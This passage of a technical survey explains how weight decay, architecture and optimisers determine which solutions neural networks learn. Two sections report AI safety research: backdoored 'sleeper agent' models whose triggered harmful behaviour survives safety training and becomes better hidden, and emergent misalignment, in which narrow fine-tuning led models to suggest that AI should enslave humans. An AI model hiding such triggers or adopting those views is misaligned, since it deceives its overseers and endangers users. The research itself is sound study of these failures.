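Decay can therefore help simply by keeping logits small enough for learning to continue. This shows that a falling weight norm isn't necessary for grokking, but efficiency may still matter when decay is present. Rounding errors can stop a network from leaving a memorised solution, but they don't explain why a network that already has the general rule would return to memorising, or why the dataset size at which this happens hardly depends on the decay.

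Grokking may also depend on a norm other than the Euclidean norm, which weight decay reduces. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) obtains grokking with penalties on the absolute values of the weights or on the singular values of weight matrices. With the penalty on absolute values, the Euclidean norm rose even as the network generalised. One could extend the efficiency account to such cases by measuring a circuit's output relative to the quantity being penalised.

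Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that their experiments refute explanations based on weight decay. Their networks generalised without decay while their norms increased. But these networks learned from the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked a similar task. Without the teacher, networks generalised within 15,000 steps only when trained with decay. The experiments show that a teacher can replace decay, but they are weaker evidence about what happens without a teacher.

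Gning and Dohmatob's *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) uses a solvable model to show how the loss alone can remove memorisation. Each example has one core feature that always matches the label but has a small scale $\varepsilon$, and many nuisance features that are pure noise. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each nuisance feature by its own weight. The nuisance weights quickly fit most of the training labels by chance, while $uv$ grows slowly because the core feature is so small. If there are fewer nuisance features than examples, they can't fit the labels exactly, and the remaining error increases $uv$. As the core feature accounts for more of the prediction, the loss gradient shrinks the nuisance weights, even without weight decay.

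If there are more nuisance features than training examples, the model can memorise every example without error, so training gives the core feature no lasting support. In the small-signal limit that Gning and Dohmatob analyse, weight decay then shrinks that feature to zero, and accuracy on new examples ends at 50%, no better than guessing.

### Circuits that no training example uses

A circuit that is inactive on all the training data gets no loss gradient. If it also shares no weights with other circuits, only weight decay changes it, and a fraction $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of each weight remains after $t$ steps. The circuit's output usually depends on several weight matrices in sequence, so the output shrinks faster than any single weight. If the output is proportional to the product of $\kappa$ matrices, the fraction of it that remains is $e^{-\kappa\eta\lambda t}$.

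The table applies this to a long stretch of pretraining and to fine-tuning, both with a weight decay of 0.1. The last row assumes that the circuit gives one of two responses a logit lead of 10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995%.

| | 100,000 pretraining steps | 10,000 fine-tuning steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average learning rate | 0.00015 | 0.00001 |
| Share of each weight left | 22% | 99% |
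| Share of output left, two matrices | 5% | 98% |
| Share of output left, three matrices | 1% | 97% |
| Probability of the response, three matrices | 53% | 99.994% |

Pretraining would reduce the behaviour to little more than chance. Fine-tuning would leave it practically unchanged.

Real unused circuits may not follow these figures closely, because they share weights with circuits that the model uses on the training data. The loss gradient maintains those shared weights, which can preserve the unused circuit far longer than the table suggests. The gradient can also change the shared weights to improve the other circuits, which can destroy the unused one much sooner.

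Normalisation layers weaken the estimate too, because they undo any shrinkage shared by all their incoming weights. An unused circuit fades only relative to the layer's other inputs. If it supplies all of the layer's input whenever it is active, it could keep its full effect even after its weights had shrunk to 22% of their original size.

An unused circuit can still have a nonzero gradient. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training example passes back no gradient, but many other components are never completely off. AdamW rescales even very small gradients, so they can change a weight much more than decay does.

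The results of D'Angelo and colleagues do not settle how much these corrections matter. Matching the effective learning rate was enough to reproduce the loss curve, so direct shrinkage seems to have had little effect on average performance. But a circuit that no training example uses does not affect this average, so the experiment could not detect its disappearance. Researchers could test this directly by planting a circuit in several copies of a model, training them further with different amounts of weight decay on data that never activates the circuit, and measuring its strength during training.

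### Planted behaviours after safety training

Experiments with hidden behaviours come closest to such a test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do something harmful when a certain trigger appeared in the input and to behave normally otherwise. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these behaviours could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke unsafe behaviour. In some cases adversarial training made models better at recognising their triggers, and so better at hiding the behaviour.

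This persistence matches the prediction in the fine-tuning column, but we would expect the same result with no weight decay at all. If the trigger never appears in safety training, the loss gradient does little to change the response to it. Adversarial training does penalise the unsafe behaviour, but a model can reduce its loss by narrowing the conditions under which the behaviour appears. The experiments therefore support the claim that decay doesn't remove planted behaviours during training of this length, but they don't show whether it would over a run as long as pretraining.

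Further training can erase an ability much faster when the new task reuses the same weights. Singh and colleagues trained a network to add with one modulus, then continued training it with another. Accuracy on the first task collapsed almost immediately. When they added a teacher's output probabilities to the training, the network kept nearly perfect accuracy on the first task while it learned the second. Both tasks use the same number inputs, so the new gradients probably overwrote the circuit for the old modulus. A response to a rare trigger may survive further training because ordinary examples make little use of the weights specific to it.

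### When decay works against the intended target

Decay helps in modular addition because the designers want a rule that works for all pairs, and memorising several thousand answers takes larger weights than the rule does. The contrast may be less clear in larger tasks. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation depends on no circuits falling between the memorising and general groups, whereas a language model combines many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds.

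Weight decay can improve performance on new data without removing memorisation. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million images, with the same number of steps for each. On the smaller datasets, classifiers with decay still got every training image right but made fewer errors on new images than classifiers without decay.

The model of Gning and Dohmatob shows how decay can remove the very feature that the designers want. With fewer nuisance features than examples, the strength of the core feature settles at

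$$\theta=1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}$$

or at zero if this is negative. Here 1 is the ideal value, and $q$ is the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, $q$ is about 0.1. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, a decay of 0.001 erases the core feature completely, although it predicts every label correctly. Accuracy on new examples already fails to reach 95% at a decay of about 0.00017. If the core feature is ten times larger, both limits are ten times higher. Even a perfectly reliable feature can thus have weak support from the loss if its scale is small.

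A feature can also have weak support because it is rare. In the one-parameter model under AdamW, a feature that appears in 1% of examples keeps about half of the strength that the objective favours, while one that appears in 0.01% keeps about 9% under the same assumptions. Rare behaviour can matter a great deal to designers, for example when a model should refuse a dangerous request that almost never occurs in training.

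Some rare knowledge cannot be replaced by a general rule. A network that learns the rule for addition can discard its memorised answers, but a language model has to memorise the date of a little-known event because nothing else implies it. Weight decay shrinks the weights that store such a fact just as it shrinks those that store unwanted memorised answers, so the fact is retained only if it appears often enough in the training data.

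## How architecture and optimiser choose among solutions that fit equally well

Weight decay is a rule that developers add to shrink a network's weights. But even without weight decay or gradient noise, training reaches some solutions much more readily than others that fit the data equally well. The solution it reaches depends on the network's structure and on how the optimiser turns gradients into steps.

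### The kernel

The loss depends on a network's outputs, but an optimiser can only move the parameters. Let $f$ be the list of outputs on all training inputs, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is $J^\top\nabla_f L$, where $\nabla_f L$ is the gradient with respect to the outputs. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the outputs therefore move at the rate

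$$\dot f=-JJ^\top\,\nabla_f L=-K\,\nabla_f L$$

The matrix $K$ gets its name from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot and Gabriel, 2018). Its entry for two inputs gives how a step on one changes the output for the other.

With a squared-error loss, $\nabla_f L$ is simply the error $f-y$. The matrix $K$ has a set of perpendicular directions that it stretches without turning. If it stretches a direction by the factor $k$, the error along that direction falls as

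$$e(t)=e^{-kt}\,e(0)$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Take two directions with equal initial errors, one with $k=1$ and one with $k=0.01$. At $t=4.6$ the first error has fallen to 1% of its initial size, while 96% of the second remains. The second needs until $t=460$ to reach 1%, which at a learning rate of 0.01 means 46,000 steps instead of 460. The loss punishes both errors equally, so the difference comes entirely from $K$.

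Weight decay widens this difference. If $K$ stays fixed and the weights and outputs start at zero, $k$ plays the same role as the curvature in the one-parameter model, so a decay of 0.1 again leaves 91% of the first direction and 9% of the second. The architecture therefore helps determine which features are weak enough for decay to remove.

Without decay, training eventually removes the error in every direction with a positive $k$. The architecture still affects predictions on new inputs, because gradient descent with a fixed $J$ ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. Suppose a model computes $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, both weights start at zero, and the only training example has features $(1,\,0.1)$ and correct output 1. Every gradient is a multiple of $(1,\,0.1)$, so training ends at weights $(0.99,\,0.099)$. The first feature then supplies 99% of the output and the second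 1%, although either could supply all of it. On a new input where the two features disagree, the model mostly follows the first, even if the designers wanted it to follow the second.

These calculations assume that $K$ stays constant during training, which *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes as a good approximation for sufficiently wide networks. In the two-weight model with output $uv$, however, $K$ is $u^2+v^2$, and label noise reduced it from 16 to 2. When $K$ changes, the equation for $\dot f$ still holds at every moment, but the error no longer follows a single exponential.

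### Low frequencies first

A low-frequency function varies slowly as its input changes, and a high-frequency function varies rapidly. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the training of wide networks splits into directions with separate speeds, as in the calculation above. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the network learns smoother patterns faster. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency. A wave of frequency 50 would then take 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5, the same ratio as for the two directions above.

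In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) used full-batch gradient descent to train a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one. This tendency is called spectral bias.

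Spectral bias can protect a model from noise in its labels. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network learned the true labels before it fitted the noise. Its best validation score hardly depended on the size of the noise, if training stopped in time. Low-frequency noise did lower the best score, because the network learned it early. The bias delays learning of rapidly varying functions, whether they are noise or part of what the network is meant to learn.

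Other details of the architecture and the data also affect the order in which a network learns frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks* shows that two-layer networks without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input) cannot represent functions with odd frequencies, including some very simple ones. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape.

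*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a smoother function is not always better, since changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequency overall while lowering it near the examples of each class.

Frequency also has little to do with most of what designers care about in a language model. The LessWrong post *qapr 4 inductive biases* points out that the functions a kernel favours are easy to rank by frequency, but not by how strongly they incline a network towards a particular behaviour.

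### How much parameter space a function occupies

Gradient descent may also find simple functions because more parameter settings compute them. Rahaman and colleagues found evidence for this when they shifted the weights of a trained network in random directions. The shifts disrupted the high-frequency parts of its output much more than the low-frequency parts. They infer that parameters must be finely tuned to each other to express high frequencies, and that the settings that do so occupy only a small volume of parameter space.

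The differences in volume can be enormous. A yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no inputs has a truth table with 128 rows, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. If random weights produced them all equally often, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$. In a network with one hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons, the hidden neurons' outputs are never negative, so if the 40 output weights and the output bias are all negative, the network outputs "no" for every input. With random signs this happens with probability $2^{-41}$, or about $5\times10^{-13}$, which makes this constant function at least $10^{26}$ times as likely as it would be if all functions were equally likely.

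Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that deep networks with random weights favour simple functions. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling of networks that fit the data, and argued that the preference for some functions over others doesn't come mainly from the optimiser. Their 2023 paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, attributes the success of deep networks to structured data and a built-in bias towards simple functions. According to the volume hypothesis, a similar claim about generalisation, most by far of the volume of parameter settings that fit the training data belongs to settings that also do well on new data.

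*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn at random from a bounded range. The proof assumes that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, computes the correct function almost exactly. The large network can contain the small one if the weights leading into $w$ neurons per layer take suitable values. There are about $wWD$ such weights, and the rest can vary much more freely. Good settings therefore make up at least a fraction $e^{-C}$ of the allowed volume, where $C$ is $wWD$ times $d$ and logarithmic factors.

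A setting that is wrong on a fraction $t$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-t)^n$, which is less than $e^{-tn}$. The bad settings that fit the training data therefore make up at most about $e^{-tn}$ of all settings. Once $t$ is somewhat larger than $C/n$, they are rare compared with the good ones. For $w=10$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the large network has about ten million weights, but $wWD$ is only 100,000.

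This guarantee still requires far more examples than most of the experiments below used, and it gets weaker as the network gets wider. It is also fragile when labels are wrong. If an adversary corrupts a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels, Madhow and Wang bound the error by roughly $W\epsilon$, where $W$ is the network's width. At a width of 1,000, this bound is uninformative once more than 0.1% of the labels are corrupt.

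In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) found that width and depth can have opposite effects on how well random weights that fit the data generalise. They studied models that learn a matrix as a product of several weight matrices, from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. As width grows with the measurements fixed, random weights that fit them end up predicting new measurements no better than random weights chosen without any data. Gradient descent is known to do well in such cases, so good generalisation requires it here. As depth grows, random weights that fit the measurements generalise perfectly in the limit, at least without activation functions and with suitably normalised weights.

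The statistics of random products help explain the contrast. Each entry of a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries become independent in the limit of infinite width, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. But a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, which brings it close to rank 1. Random sampling then favours low-rank matrices, which helps if the true matrix has low rank. The width result doesn't cover ReLU networks because the proof requires an activation function that changes sign with its input.

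### Random search instead of gradient descent

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) by training networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, repeatedly draws all weights at random until a network classifies every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and they concluded that networks can generalise without any special bias from gradient descent.

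Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses. Enlarging the weights lowers the loss without changing any answer, so they normalised the size of each layer's weights before grouping the networks by loss. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With weights this large, a network's loss is already very low when it first gets every answer right, and its gradients become too small for SGD to improve it further. Peleg and Hein also used Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that makes the starting weights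 smaller in wider layers. The table gives the average accuracy of networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from properly scaled weights | 96.3% |

Guess and check did about equally well at every weight scale, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change the network's classifications. SGD improved almost all the networks that guess and check had found, even though they already fitted the training images perfectly.

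The size of the optimiser's contribution depends on how one measures it. Guessing would get about 50%, so the architecture and the 16 images account for 33 of the 46 percentage points that properly started SGD gains over guessing. But SGD also removes nearly four fifths of the errors that remain after random search. These numbers are compatible with the claim that architecture accounts for most of the gain and with the claim that SGD matters a great deal, but not with the claim that the optimiser adds little.

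The two groups also disagree about width. Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks did better under guess and check when compared at equal normalised loss. Peleg and Hein normalised the loss by how sharply the output responds to the input, and found that wider networks did worse at equal loss. When networks weren't grouped by loss, the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed with width, while that of SGD improved. Extra depth made guess and check worse, and either made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

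Random search cannot answer this question for realistic datasets because it would take too many tries. A random function gives 16 correct yes-or-no answers once in 65,536 tries, and 32 correct answers about once in four billion. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time, and again found similar accuracy. But they point out that these methods search near the current weights and so don't sample by volume. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 13 optimisers, two of them without gradients, on a 13-layer image classifier. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well.

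### The largest margin

SGD can keep improving a network that already gets every training answer right because the logistic loss, the standard loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. A linear classifier computes $w\cdot x$ and uses its sign to choose the class. If $m_i$ is this output for example $i$, counted as positive when the sign is right, the example's loss is $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$. Once $m_i$ is large, the example's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{-m_i}$, so an example with $m_i = 20$ contributes about 1/22,000 as much to the gradient as one with $m_i = 10$.

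As $w$ grows, such gaps widen, and almost all of the update comes from the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. Eventually $w$ points in the direction of a weighted sum of these examples alone. This condition defines the separator with the largest margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data converges to this direction from any starting weights. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several later proofs of convergence to large margins under the logistic loss.

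The direction of $w$ converges very slowly. The length of $w$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the remaining gap in direction shrinks in inverse proportion to that logarithm, so the gap at 1,000 steps takes until step 1,000,000 to halve. Peleg and Hein found that SGD started from oversized weights left small margins, which is consistent with this slow convergence. With properly scaled initial weights, wider networks reached larger margins and higher test accuracy.

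Adam converges to a different separator from gradient descent. In the earlier example with features $(1,\,0.1)$, now with a class label instead of a numerical output, gradient descent from zero produces weights in the ratio 10 to 1. Adam's rescaling makes both weights grow equally, so their ratio is 1 to 1 and the second feature supplies 9% of the output instead of 1%. Adam's weights maximise the output for a fixed size of the largest weight, whereas gradient descent's weights maximise it for a fixed length of the weight vector. Both separators classify all the training data correctly and can make the loss arbitrarily small, so neither fits the data better.

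This result ignores the small constant in Adam's denominator. When the gradient has fallen far below $10^{-8}$, the constant dominates and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, so in theory the weights should turn towards gradient descent's limit. But in this example, raising the output by another 10 would take about 20 million steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and even then the second weight would be more than half as large as the first. The limit that ignores the constant therefore better describes runs of ordinary length.

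Weight decay turns the preference for equal weights into a constraint. Cattaneo and Shigida report Xie and Li's proof that AdamW in effect minimises the loss subject to a limit of $1/\lambda$ on the largest weight. The same limit follows from the balance between weight decay and AdamW's rescaled gradient.

### Low rank without a norm

In models that multiply matrices together, gradient descent from small weights tends to find products of low rank. Suppose a singular value of the product has the target value $\sigma$ and the current value $s$. If the product has two factors that share this value equally, very small steps give

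$$\dot s=2s\,(\sigma-s)$$

The factor $2s$ is the kernel strength, which grows as the feature grows. If two singular values start at 0.0001 and have targets of 1 and 0.1, then at $t=9.2$ the first has practically reached its target, while the second is at 0.6% of its own. If the matrix entries were themselves the parameters, both would be 99.99% of the way to their targets. With few measurements, a matrix product may fit all the data before its smaller singular values have grown, and training then stops at a low-rank matrix.

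One might hope to describe this bias as a hidden preference for the fitting matrix with the smallest norm, where a norm is any measure of size that doubles when the matrix doubles. Razin and Cohen gave a counterexample in 2020. A model has to complete the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

in which $x$ is unknown. For every norm, the completion with the smallest norm has a finite $x$. All completions also have the determinant −1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, from starting weights that are balanced between the factors, the determinant of the product never changes sign. If it starts positive, the product can therefore approach the three known entries only if $x$ grows without limit.

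For example, once the known entries are all within 0.01 of their correct values, a positive determinant requires $|x|$ to be larger than 98. As training increases $|x|$, every norm of the matrix grows while the matrix approaches rank 1, so no explicit penalty on a norm could reproduce the bias in this example.

### What a different optimiser changes

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, before taking a step. The kernel then becomes

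$$K_P=JPJ^\top$$

The architecture enters through $J$ and the optimiser through $P$, so a change in one can sometimes replace a change in the other. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of power-propagation, which replaces each weight $\theta$ by a power of a new parameter. If $\theta=\phi^2$ for positive weights, small gradient steps on $\phi$ move $\theta$ as if its gradient were multiplied by $4\theta$. A weight of 0.01 then moves a hundredth as fast as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Most weights stay near zero, so developers can delete them with little loss of performance.

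Pascanu and colleagues propose multiplying the gradients instead of changing the network. They accept that this may slow down training, because they are looking for a sparse solution rather than a fast one. They also acknowledge the objection that a change of architecture might achieve whatever an optimiser can. They reply that a developer who fine-tunes an existing model can still choose the optimiser but can no longer choose the architecture.

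The difference between AdamW's entry-by-entry rescaling and Muon's rescaling of whole matrices is visible in a single step. Let the gradient of a two-by-two weight matrix be

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0.98\end{pmatrix}$$

It has one singular value of 1.99 and one of 0.01. SGD follows $G$ itself, so it moves about 200 times as far along the strong direction as along the weak one. Adam's first step reduces every entry to its sign, which gives a matrix of ones and removes almost all movement along the weak direction. Muon sets both singular values to about 1, and its step is close to

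$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

All three steps lower the loss if they are small enough, but they change the network in different ways. Muon moves the weights as far along weak directions of the gradient as along strong ones. This helps the network learn rare features if the weak directions carry signal, but it amplifies noise if they don't.

Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that also rescales whole matrices. Without its running averages, Shampoo would take the same step as Muon without momentum. They trained networks with one hidden layer on three tasks in sequence, each a version of the MNIST digits with the pixels rearranged. They tuned each optimiser separately and started all three from identical weights. After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average test accuracy across the three tasks, because they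 forgot less of the earlier ones. Their internal activations also occupied fewer dimensions.

In a second test, a network was trained for one pass on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it still recognised some of the earlier digits, and Adam still did worse when its learning rate was lowered. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD treats each weight separately, so it overshoots and then corrects, and this wasted movement spreads the learned information over more dimensions than necessary. An optimiser that accounts for interactions between weights would avoid much of this movement.

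The experiments used very small networks, and Pascanu and colleagues present them as illustrations of their position, not as a contribution to method. In the first test they also stopped training on each task according to test accuracy, so the networks didn't necessarily have equal training losses. The results still show why comparing ordinary test accuracy can miss an optimiser's influence. Networks trained with thirteen different optimisers may all generalise well to new images from the same source but differ in what they forget when training continues.

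No optimiser is best for every dataset either. Pascanu and colleagues cite an analysis by Amari and colleagues in which preconditioning generalises better than plain gradient descent when labels are noisy and worse when they are clean. Whether Adam tends towards flat or sharp regions also depends on the amount of minibatch noise.

### Equal loss and different downstream skill

Language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. Hong Liu and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using simplified datasets for which they knew the lowest possible loss and could verify that models had reached it. Downstream performance still changed when they continued pretraining after the loss had converged, used a larger model, or changed the training algorithm.

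Among models with the same minimal loss, the flatter ones tended to do better downstream. Liu and colleagues also proved that ordinary minibatch noise pushes language models towards flatter minima, even without label noise. This may be because the modified loss penalises gradient noise. When a model's probabilities match the true ones, the covariance of its single-example gradients equals the curvature matrix of the loss, so the penalty on gradient noise is a penalty on total curvature, as it is with noisy labels.

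This supports the earlier conjecture that text can act like data with noisy labels. It is also consistent with the two OLMo runs of Merrill and colleagues, which had nearly equal losses but different scores on test questions. Cattaneo and Shigida cite recent findings that link the sharpness of a pretrained model to how much it forgets during later training and how much performance it loses when developers store its weights with fewer digits.

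The effect of continued pretraining need not contradict the golden-path experiments. Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had converged, which gives a slow drift more time to accumulate. Large pretraining runs tend to stop before the loss levels off, so drift may affect them less than it affects models trained on the simplified datasets.

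## When the solution that training favours is not the intended one

As the red-door mazes illustrate, a model's outputs show which of two solutions it has learned only on inputs where the solutions disagree. Researchers have therefore built datasets in which two rules always agree, trained models on them, and tested the models on inputs where the rules give different answers.

### Ignoring a feature that works

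In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label. A single threshold on the simple feature separates the two classes. In a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs four or six thresholds. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label but leaves its overall distribution unchanged.

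Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features affected neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This was still true with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could have learned the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the data lacked the simple feature.

In one experiment, each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to distinguish the vehicles alone.

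In these tests, the bias only affected which of the equally accurate solutions training found. It also lowered ordinary test accuracy when Shah and colleagues limited the simple feature to predicting at most 95% of the labels, while every complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks scored about 95% on test data and still relied only on the simple feature. They got 98% to 99.9% of the training examples right, so they seem to have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't help. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help either, because they all ignored the same features.

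Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general definition of a feature. Researchers therefore use artificial datasets like these, in which the features are obvious. Natural data rarely contain two perfect and cleanly separated rules. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for a model than another's.

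### Gradient starvation

A network may fail to learn a feature because another feature has already removed the error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a study of how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) analysed it for classifiers trained with the logistic loss.

If $m$ is again the classifier's output on an example, positive when the sign is right, every feature in that example gets a gradient proportional to

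$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.007 when $m=5$. It is the same for all features in the example, whichever of them produced the output.

Suppose every example contains two features, with kernel strengths of 1 and 0.01. Trained alone, the weak feature would eventually raise the output to 5. The strong feature does this a hundred times sooner, and the gradient is small after that. When the model trains on both, the weak feature therefore contributes only about 0.1 in the time it would have needed to reach 5 alone.

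By Pezeshki and colleagues' definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples.

In the calculation above, the weak feature still supplies 1% of the output, but the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the complex features completely. The difference may arise because the calculation keeps the kernel fixed. In models that multiply weights together, a feature becomes easier to learn as it grows, so the feature that grows first gains a further advantage.

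Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a small network to separate two curved groups of points. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the vertical position of the points. Weight decay, dropout, Adam and longer training did not restore the curved boundary.

A penalty on the squared outputs opposes the training objective, because it limits confidence in correct answers, but it leads to a boundary with more room on both sides. The logistic loss rewards ever larger outputs, but with this penalty the total is lowest when all training examples have the same moderate output. A network that uses only horizontal position gives points near the boundary a smaller output than points far from it, so it can lower the penalised loss by using vertical position too.

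Whether this is an improvement depends on later inputs. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can prevent overfitting by keeping the network from learning weaker features, if the dominant feature stays reliable.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skill at the game but used it to pursue the wrong goal.

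The agent still picks up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

The rewards alone can't correct the agent's goal. Once the agent reaches the end of nearly every training level, nearly every attempt earns 10 points. Policy-gradient methods subtract a typical score from each attempt's score, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. The logistic gradient vanishes in a similar way when one feature has removed the error.

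Even "the end of the level" is an ambiguous goal. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall where the coin had been, and it kept running right in all 114 cases. But the critic, a network that estimates future reward to guide the agent's training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different goals from the same rewards.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it as often as the baseline did, it loses less than 1% of its total reward because of these levels. This small loss was probably enough because the agent had nothing left to learn from most of the other levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins everywhere.

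Agents trained to reach a piece of cheese in or near the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on its location unless the region where it could appear during training was quite large. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not rewarded colour over shape, and whether the gem was the wrong choice depends on what the designers wanted.

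### Narrow training that makes a model harmful in general

The features a language model has already learned affect what it learns during fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50% of the time after fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

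Fine-tuning on insecure code did not make the model harmful in general when the user in the training examples asked for such code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. They also found that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model harmful in general when it has only been through pretraining, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training.

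In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced stronger versions of the effect with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment reached 40% with these datasets. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on the financial data.

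A model that gives bad advice only about medicine would fit the medical data just as well as one that is harmful in general. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues investigated why training leads to the second. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights, measured by norm, and gives a more stable solution. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed the general misalignment by adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Once they removed the penalty, a small amount of further training was enough for the misalignment to spread.

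### Why the narrow solution is harder to keep

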